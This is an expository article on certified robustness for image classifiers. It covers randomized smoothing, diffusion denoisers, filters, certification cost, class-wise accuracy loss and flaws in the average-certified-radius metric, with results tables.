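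In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman, Sun and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to a ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet pictures. Its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was only 4%. The network had not been trained on noise this strong, so it often misclassified the noisy copies, leaving the winning class with too small a share of the votes for a useful certificate.

Their solution was a denoiser D, a neural network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one:

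g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(D(x + ε)) = c )

As with any fixed filter, the guarantee still holds because D becomes part of the base classifier. The radius applies to D and f combined, not to f alone.

The denoiser has an easier task than the filters in earlier sections because it only has to remove noise that the defender added from a known distribution, not a perturbation chosen by the attacker. A poor denoiser makes the certified radius smaller, but the radius is still valid even if the attacker knows everything about the denoiser.

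Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser either to match the pixels of the clean image or to make the classifier give the same answer as on the clean image. The second goal worked better on CIFAR-10, but it requires gradients from the classifier, which users of a commercial image service don't have. For that case, the researchers trained the denoiser on substitute networks. They applied the method to services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

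The table shows certified accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| ℓ2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser trained on the classifier itself | Denoiser trained on substitutes | No denoiser, classifier trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 50% | 48% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 14% | 12% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 6% | 4% | 29% |

The denoiser made smoothing usable without retraining the classifier, and training the denoiser on substitute classifiers lowered accuracy by only about two points. But a classifier trained on noisy inputs did much better, especially at large radii.

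### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they are already trained for this task. Using an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier, without retraining either, they reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result by any method. Part of the improvement over Salman and colleagues' 33% may come from a more accurate classifier.

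The system uses only one of the diffusion model's many steps, the one whose noise level matches σ. The model estimates the noise in the image, and the system subtracts that estimate. Using more steps would take longer and let errors build up.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, examined what this single step leaves behind. If the added noise is σ·e and the model's estimate of e is ê, the denoised image is

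x + σ · (e − ê)

The classifier receives the clean image plus an error multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew with the noise level. A classifier trained on natural photographs can misclassify these denoised images.

Hedayatnia and colleagues retrained the classifier to tolerate these errors, so they lost the advantage of leaving it unchanged. For each training image, they drew random noise and adjusted it with a gradient step to make the denoised image harder to classify. They then trained the classifier on the result. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet.

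| Classifier behind the diffusion model | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Retrained on ordinary denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Retrained on hard denoised images | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

These figures are not comparable with Carlini and colleagues' 71% because the classifiers differ. The figures also come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of up to five percentage points, and some of the differences between the two kinds of retraining could be due to chance.

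The CIFAR-10 test used 500 images. At a radius of 0.5, the three versions reached 45.2%, 57.0% and 62.8%. SmoothAdv, an earlier method that uses adversarial training and no denoiser, did slightly better, with 63.4%. But at a radius of 1.0, it reached 39.6%, compared with 46.6% for the new method.

### Noise with a bilateral filter

In June 2026, Stalder and colleagues tested a much simpler combination. Their system adds Gaussian noise to the image, applies a bilateral filter ten times and classifies the result. They used the same noise and filter during training.

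They argue that noise and filters stop different kinds of attack. Within the attacker's limit, the classifier errs on some region of the possible perturbations. Suppose the volume of this region is fixed but its shape can vary.

The idealized filter fails only if this region extends close to the clean image, and a region of small volume can reach that close only as a thin filament.

Noise moves the attacked image in a random direction, which will usually take it out of a thin region of misclassified images. An attack can survive noise only if this region is compact, like a ball around the attacked image. To survive filtering as well, the attack needs a region that also extends close to the clean image, which requires more volume. Combining the defences should therefore stop some attacks that would get past either one alone.

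The argument applies only roughly to the experiment. No real filter leaves clean images unchanged, as Stalder and colleagues acknowledge. The noise is also much larger than the attacks. Its standard deviation is about 46 grey levels, which moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of about 9.9, while the ℓ∞ attacks in the test move it at most 1.7. Nearly all noisy copies therefore fall well outside the region the argument describes.

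The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for EfficientNet-B0, a compact network. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. The averaging attack is a version of PGD that averages gradients over random draws of the noise. FGSM, the first APGD column and the averaging attack use ε = 0.03, or about 8/255.

| Defence | FGSM | APGD, ℓ∞ | Averaging attack | APGD, ℓ2 size 0.51 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
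| None | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Bilateral filter | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Noise | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% | 43.0% |
| Filter, then noise | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% | 41.8% |
| Noise, then filter | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% | 47.2% |

Under the ℓ∞ version of APGD, the filter alone added 0.8 points to accuracy and noise alone added 25.3, but noise followed by the filter added 36.3. The combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains for four of the five attacks. At classification time, applying the filter 50 times instead of ten raised accuracy under the averaging attack to 30.8%, although a fast form of adversarial training reached 40.3%.

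Filtering after adding noise gave no extra benefit on a set of ten ImageNet classes. Under APGD with ε of about 4/255, noise alone gave 38.2% and noise followed by the filter gave 37.9%.

These results are measured rather than proven, so stronger attacks could lower them. The averaging attack cut the combination's accuracy from 36.5% to 18.9% with only two random draws per step. Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack that replaces the noise with its average, which is zero, and computes gradients through the filter alone. On adversarially trained networks, the combination still helped against this attack, but its unusually large advantage at high perturbation sizes disappeared. They suspect that the filter partly hides the gradient from other attacks.

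With adversarial training, the largest network with the preprocessor reached 74.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, compared with 73.7% for the best comparable network without it. However, the standard AutoAttack does not average over the defence's noise. A version that does lowered the result to 73.0%, which erases the claimed lead. The reduction in training computation is more convincing, since the network with the preprocessor needed only about 35% as much.

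The theorem would apply if this system took a vote over many noisy copies, because the noise comes before the filter. But at this noise level, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 0.68, less than half the length of the ℓ∞ attacks in the table.

### A Sobel filter inside randomized smoothing

A search of arXiv found no study of a Sobel filter inside randomized smoothing, but the smoothing theorem still determines what guarantee such a system would have.

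A system can combine filtering and added noise by adding noise to the image, computing the Sobel edge map of each noisy copy, and classifying the edge maps. The Sobel filter is then part of the base classifier, so the certified radius applies to changes in the original image, not in the edge map. With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the votes for one class, the radius is still 0.58. The filter could include a threshold, or the system could use the Canny detector instead, because the theorem does not require the base classifier to be differentiable.

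If the system computes the edge map before adding the noise, the radius refers to changes in the edge map, not in the image. For a greyscale image, ignoring its borders, the Sobel filter can make a perturbation up to eight times as long. The four-pixel stripes from the earlier example reach this limit on a flat area. A radius of 0.58 in the edge map therefore guarantees a radius of only 0.07 in the image.

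To certify 0.58 in the image with the same votes, the system would have to add noise of 8σ to the edge map. Noise of σ added before the filter gives Gx and Gy a standard deviation of 3.46σ. Adding the noise first therefore gives the same guarantee and disturbs the edges less.

The guarantee would be useful only if the classifier could still recognize the noisy edge maps. At σ = 0.25, noise on a flat area produces an average Sobel response of about 277 grey levels, the same as a real edge 69 grey levels high, so false edges would hide much of the picture. At σ = 0.02, the false edges would match a real edge 5.5 grey levels high, but the certified radius would be 0.08 even if all 100,000 votes agreed.

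Retraining the classifier on noisy edge maps would help, but in principle the retrained classifier could not outperform the best classifier that receives the noisy images, because that classifier could compute the edges internally. A blur or a trained denoiser looks more promising than Sobel, which removes little random noise relative to the edges.

### The cost of voting

A fixed filter adds one quick operation per image, which took well under a millisecond in Mukta and colleagues' tests of Gaussian blur. Even ten passes of the bilateral filter on a CIFAR-10 image take only about 3.6 million arithmetic operations, or 0.2% of what the smallest of Stalder and colleagues' adversarially trained networks uses.

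Randomized smoothing runs the classifier at least 100 times to make a prediction and usually 100,000 times to produce a certificate. In Mukta and colleagues' tests, MobileNetV2 took 0.39 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a prediction from 100 runs would take 39 seconds and a certificate almost 11 hours.

Graphics processors are much faster because they handle many copies at once. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.8 seconds per certificate on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds on ImageNet, using an Nvidia A100.

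A denoiser adds computation for every noisy copy. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' ImageNet system, each copy passes through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters before it reaches a classifier with 87 million. The robustness in Carlini and colleagues' title is "free" only in that it needs no extra training.

An operator can certify a sample of test images once to estimate certified accuracy, and then only make predictions in daily use. Users would still get the smoothed classifier's answers, but without a certified radius for each one.

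### Cheaper certificates

Using fewer copies lowers the largest radius that the system can certify. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed choosing the number of copies separately for each image. A small first batch gives a rough range for the winning class's vote share. A table computed in advance then gives the smallest number of copies that keeps the loss of radius below a chosen limit.

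On ImageNet with σ = 1.0, varying the number of noisy copies per image cut the time for a test run from 962 to 250 minutes, and no certified radius shrank by more than 0.05. This method used an average of about 26,000 copies per image. Giving every image 26,000 copies took equally long but reduced some radii by 0.35. It also certified no images at a radius of 3.5, because even a unanimous vote across 26,000 copies gives a radius of only about 3.46. Varying the number certified 13.4% of images at that radius, because images with nearly unanimous votes received more copies.

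The method keeps a guarantee for each image, but the true confidence may be slightly lower than stated. This is because the published algorithm uses the first batch to choose the predicted class and the number of copies, then includes that batch in the final count. Drawing a fresh final sample would fix this. The time saved also varies, and was only 11% when Lin and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with σ = 0.5.

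Lin and colleagues' own method, published in April 2026, runs the network once on the original image rather than on noisy copies. It estimates how noise would change the class scores, assuming that the network's internal features respond linearly. It converts this estimate into a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random sets of class probabilities that add up to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from this distribution takes little compute, and the samples replace the votes from noisy copies.

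| Device, network and dataset | Ordinary smoothing | Laplace-bridged smoothing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 9.8 s | 0.7 s | 14× |
| Nvidia A100, vision transformer, ImageNet | 123.5 s | 10.8 s | 11× |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33× |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494× |

Lin and colleagues say that the method preserves formal guarantees, but their own results give reason to doubt this. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, they report a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 85.4% with the method and 8.4% with ordinary smoothing. Both figures should measure how often the correct class wins more than half of the votes, and 100,000 real votes are enough to determine this for almost every image. The approximation therefore does not describe how this network behaves under noise.

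The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at an L2 distance of about 28 from the original.

The method also has a reported certified accuracy of 81.1% at a radius of 0.5, although its predictions come from one run of an undefended network. In Stalder and colleagues' test, an ℓ2 attack of almost the same size cut a different undefended network's accuracy to 1.3%. The method's certified radii are better read as estimates than as proofs unless a stronger argument supports them.

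*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) gives up the per-image proof in exchange for speed. Its proxy certificate approves an answer if the classifier is confident enough on a single noisy copy. To set the confidence threshold, the operator runs the full certification on a few hundred unlabelled images. The method then chooses a threshold that gives the proxy at most a 5% chance, averaged over future images, of approving an answer that an attack has changed.

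On ImageNet with ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the proxy replaced 1,950 certification runs with one. The system still needed 50 runs to choose the class, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51, a 39-fold reduction. Certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. At a radius of 0.5, it fell from 47.6% to 28.0%, and at 0.75 the proxy approved nothing. The proxy's figures include some approvals that a full certificate would not support.

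A slower version runs the full certification whenever the proxy rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, it approved 72.4% of answers, compared with 70.1% for full certification alone. However, it needed 829 runs per image, only 2.4 times fewer than full certification.

The 5% limit is an average over images, so the error rate can be higher for some classes. It also assumes that the attacker does not influence which images the system receives. An attacker who can also choose the images could pick ones on which the proxy is most often wrong.

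## How much clean accuracy is lost?

The filters and noise levels described so far lower clean accuracy by as little as one or two percentage points and as much as about 40. The loss has three causes. First, a filter or added noise can erase information that distinguishes the classes. Second, the classifier can receive images unlike those in its training data. Third, a vote over noisy copies can move the boundaries between classes, leaving some images on the wrong side. Retraining cannot restore erased information, but it recovers much of the accuracy lost to unfamiliar images and some of the accuracy lost to moved boundaries.

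### Lost information and unfamiliar images

A fixed filter involves no vote, so it causes only the first two kinds of damage. Retraining the classifier on filtered images helps to separate them, because most of the remaining loss comes from missing information. Borji trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on edge maps, and it was still about 40 points less accurate than one trained on photographs. The SSCNets mask, also with retraining, lowered accuracy by 3.8 points at its chosen threshold and by more at higher ones. In *FAdeML*, averaging over more than 32 pixels erased the features that distinguish traffic signs. A 3×3 median filter lowered MobileNet's accuracy by 7.6 points, but this loss is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues did not retrain the network.

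Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images because random noise makes images so unfamiliar. In one test, they varied the training noise while keeping σ at 0.5 for the vote. Any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to lower it more than too much.

A denoiser makes the noisy copies more like the images the classifier was trained on, and retraining can recover more of the lost accuracy. In the ImageNet systems that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified at a radius of 0.5, clean accuracy was 73% without retraining, 76% after retraining on ordinary denoised images and 79% after retraining on hard ones. For the CIFAR-10 systems certified at a radius of 1.0, the figures were 62.0%, 72.8% and 75.2%. Certified accuracy also rose, so recovering this clean accuracy did not require giving up robustness.

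### A class that disappears

Voting can cause errors even when the base classifier makes none. Suppose each input is a single number. Class A occupies the interval from −w to w, class B occupies the rest of the line, and the base classifier labels every number correctly. At the centre of the interval, the share of noisy copies that stay inside it is

P(A) = 2Φ(w/σ) − 1

Class A wins the vote only if this share exceeds one half, which requires σ to be smaller than w/0.674. At larger σ, class A loses even at its own centre and disappears from the smoothed classifier. With w = 0.5, this happens once σ exceeds about 0.74.

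| σ | Votes for A at the centre | Half-width of A after smoothing | Certified radius at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.4% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 68.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 59.5% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 52.5% | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 49.5% | None | None for A |

More noise lowers the certified radius here because the votes for A fall faster than σ rises, even though the radius formula multiplies by σ. At σ = 0.75, the smoothed classifier returns B for every number on the line, including those in A's interval. Cohen and colleagues used the same construction to show how much a certified radius can understate the true robustness. At the centre of A's interval, B has 50.5% of the votes and a certified radius of about 0.01, although no perturbation can change the answer.

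Retraining could in principle fix this. If the base classifier labelled everything from −0.63 to 0.63 as A, the majority vote at σ = 0.75 would move the boundaries back to −0.5 and 0.5, though the certified radius at the centre would still be only 0.18. But ordinary training on noisy images might not produce this classifier, because it optimizes for correct answers on individual noisy copies rather than for a correct majority vote.

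Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, analysed the same effect in more dimensions. When one of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1, the smoothed classifier stops predicting that class at σ = 1.48 on a line, 0.65 in three dimensions and 0.14 in fifty. Noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, so most noisy copies leave the ball once σ√d exceeds its radius. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a ball of radius 0.5 would disappear at σ ≈ 0.009, or about 2 grey levels.

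Real classes are not small balls, but Mohapatra and colleagues also give a limit for much larger regions. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and a class's region fits inside the smallest ball that encloses all possible images, the class loses its certificates by σ ≈ 0.71. Cohen and colleagues still certified many CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0, so their networks must assign classes to points far outside the range of real images. Training on noise encourages this.

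Smoothing can also shrink regions that extend to infinity. The tip of a cone-shaped region moves inward by a distance proportional to σ, although a flat boundary between two classes stays where it is, as in the linear examples earlier.

With more than two classes, a class can win the vote with less than half of the noisy copies. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* points out that the shortened radius formula then certifies nothing, but the full formula can still certify a radius. If the winner has 40% of the votes, the runner-up has 10% and σ is 1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.51.

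### Some classes lose much more than others

Smoothing harms classes with compact decision regions most, so average accuracy can hide severe losses. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and smoothed them with noise of the same σ. The table shows accuracy for the worst and best of the ten classes and, in the last column, the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero.

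| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average radius, correct images | Average radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, the average radius over all images hardly changed, but accuracy on the worst class halved. Cats did badly at both low and high noise levels, while cars and ships did well.

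When a model is trained without noise, smoothing reduces its accuracy very unevenly across classes. At σ = 0.5, at least three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of 0%, while one class reached 98%. On ImageNet, accuracy for the median class fell from 78% without smoothing to 10% at σ = 0.25 and 0% at σ = 0.5.

Training on noise helps because it enlarges the regions of compact classes, which partly offsets the shrinkage from the vote. At high noise levels, however, some compact classes can expand so much that they dominate the others. Mohapatra and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies of each training image. With ten copies instead of one, accuracy on the worst class rose from 55% to 68% at σ = 0.25, but only from 22% to 28% at σ = 1.0. With 50 copies, it fell to 48% at σ = 0.25 and 3% at σ = 1.0.

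### Accuracy at each noise level

Cohen and colleagues measured the overall accuracy lost at each noise level. Their base classifiers were a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10, both trained on noisy images. At a radius of zero, the smoothed classifier has to give the right answer but need not resist any perturbation, so that column shows clean accuracy.

| ImageNet | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
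|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

| CIFAR-10 | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
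| σ = 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

No σ is best at every radius, because more noise lowers the share of votes needed to certify a radius but makes each noisy copy harder to classify. The winning class needs at least a share Φ(r/σ) of the votes to certify a radius r. For r = 0.5, that share is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, the smallest σ does best at this radius because the added difficulty of classifying noisier copies outweighs the lower vote requirement.

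At r = 1.0, σ = 0.25 would require 99.997% of the votes, a share that even 100,000 unanimous votes cannot establish. This limit causes the sudden drops to zero in the tables. The paper's summary of its ImageNet results mistakenly attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5, which cannot certify a radius above 1.9 because of the same limit. The result comes from σ = 1.0, so the matching clean accuracy is 44%, not 57%.

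Abstentions add little to the loss. At σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, using 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100 nearly eliminated abstentions but raised the share of correct answers only from 65% to 69%. Most of the abstentions were on images the smoothed classifier would have got wrong anyway.

Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy less, by about 8 points in Mądry and colleagues' early experiment on CIFAR-10. That network kept 46% accuracy under attacks with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7, and a more recent one in Stalder and colleagues' study kept 74%. The smoothed classifiers above certify at most 14% of CIFAR-10 pictures even at a smaller length of 1.5, although their figures are proven and the others are only measured.

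### A different noise level for each image

Choosing the σ that gives each image the largest radius breaks the guarantee, because the theorem compares votes taken with the same σ, and a perturbation could change which σ the system chooses. Using one σ for all images seems wasteful, though, since some remain recognizable under heavy noise and others do not.

Earlier methods avoided this but had drawbacks. Some stored a region around each image they had processed and fixed σ within it, so their answer for an image depended on the images processed before it. Another let σ vary only very slightly.

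Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that σ needs to stay constant only within the certified region around the image. (Their method is unrelated to the 2024 one with a similar name.) It works in two stages:

1. A smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level looks at the image and chooses a σ, for example from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its certificate gives a radius within which that choice cannot change.
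2. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to classify the image and gives a radius for the class.

The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system. Each stage may fail with a probability of 0.05%, so the total stays at 0.1%.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, with a diffusion model as the denoiser. Multiscale is an earlier method that also varies σ by image.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
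|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5, not retrained | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0, not retrained | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual, not retrained | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Multiscale, retrained | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, retrained | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The dual method did better than Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 but worse at 0 and 2.0. The 17.1% gain the paper reports at radius 1.0 is relative and equals 7 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the largest reported gain is 20.0% at radius 0.75, or 5.7 percentage points.

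At every radius in the table, the better of the two fixed-σ systems beat the dual method, even though only the dual method was retrained. The dual method's advantage is that one system covers the whole range of radii, whereas σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at a radius of 2.0. The extra stage raised the time per certificate from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090.

The large BEiT classifier used in fixed systems of this kind is 88.6% accurate on ImageNet without noise, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). Smoothing therefore lowers its accuracy by about 14 points at σ = 0.5 and 33 points at σ = 1.0.

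The same paper reports that taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Voting makes the likelier answer even more likely. A majority of five is right 84% of the time if each vote is right 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each vote is right 40% of the time.

### The best recent certificates

Certified accuracy has improved considerably since 2019. The table compares Cohen and colleagues' best result at each radius with two recent systems: Hedayatnia and colleagues' retrained classifier behind a diffusion model, and the system from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

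| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Dhar and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 55.6% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 41.1% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 24.8% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 56.7% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 36.8% | 46.6% |

With so few test images, the 74% on ImageNet is not clearly better than Carlini and colleagues' 71% from 2022.

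Dhar and colleagues limit how fast the network's scores can change and add randomness inside the network. If no score can change by more than twice the length of the perturbation, the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most four times that length. A gap of Δ therefore guarantees a radius of Δ/4.

Dhar and colleagues' comparison with ordinary smoothing is unreliable. For σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, they list a certified accuracy of 48.7% at a radius of 0.25 and 0% at 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at 0.5. The baseline figures at σ = 0.5 also match Cohen and colleagues' results at twice the listed radius. Dhar and colleagues write in the abstract that they do not sacrifice clean accuracy, but later write that it falls modestly.

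Other certificates need no random votes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* cites a method that certifies an ImageNet classifier with a single run of the network. At a radius of 0.14, this method reached 35.0% and smoothing with 2,000 runs reached 56.1%, though the two used different networks.

### A score that rewards ignoring hard images

Many papers score a system by its average certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences. Seven of them claimed the best results to date based on this score, though their certified accuracy was not better at every radius.

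A useless classifier can score higher than a useful one. Suppose a test set has two equally common classes and σ = 1. Classifier T always returns the first class. Classifier U gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its smoothed version is always right.

| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, T | Average radius, U |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
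| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, T always scores higher than U, although T is wrong on half of the images. T's votes are unanimous, so its radius keeps growing with the number of copies, while U's radius approaches a limit of 1.28.

The score also increases much more from improvements on easy images than on hard ones. Raising the correct class's share of the votes from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.76σ to an image's radius, while raising it from 10% to 49% adds nothing.

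To test whether this bias could explain published progress, Sun, Mao and colleagues trained networks to focus on easy images. They discarded the hard images partway through training, showed the network easy ones more often, and searched for noise that made the easy images harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, this produced the highest average radius of any method they compared. At σ = 1.0, the average radius rose from 0.534 with ordinary noise training to 0.844, while clean accuracy fell from 51.5% to 42.0%.

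Although the network was worse in other respects, its certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 20.6%. Sun, Mao and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the full distribution of vote shares, which would show how many images a method leaves misclassified.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

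Cohen and colleagues compare their results with a 2019 finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarially trained networks with higher robust accuracy tend to have lower clean accuracy. A simple example shows how this trade-off can arise. Suppose one pixel has the value +1 or −1 and indicates the right class in 90% of images. Another 10,000 pixels each have an average value of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1.

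Averaging the 10,000 pixels reduces the noise to 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every pixel by 0.06 reverses all the hints and reduces this classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel is less accurate on clean images, at 90%, but the attack doesn't lower its accuracy.

The example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it doesn't show that they do for photographs. If two images of different classes are less than 2r apart, no classifier can be right about both and keep each answer constant within a radius of r. If all images of different classes are farther apart than that, this conflict doesn't arise. People still recognize pictures after most of the attacks described earlier, so those pictures still contain enough information to be classified correctly.

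Smoothing can certify a prediction only if the base classifier chooses the same class for a large majority of noisy copies, and no amount of training can recover details that the noise hides. Mohapatra and colleagues cite impossibility proofs by Kumar, Blum and others as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and certification. But those proofs do not rule out an accurate and robust classifier that uses another kind of certificate.

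Much of the clean accuracy loss measured so far can be avoided while still using smoothing. Hedayatnia and colleagues' ImageNet system has higher certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 than Cohen and colleagues', and also higher clean accuracy (79% compared with 67%). Part of this gain comes from stronger networks.

Sun, Mao and colleagues' experiments provide a closer comparison, because the networks share a design and a noise level. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, ordinary noise training gave 68.7% clean accuracy and 23.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0. Discarding hard images and repeating easy ones left clean accuracy nearly unchanged at 68.5% and raised certified accuracy to 32.4%. Adding the search for harder noise raised certified accuracy to 38.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 59.3%.
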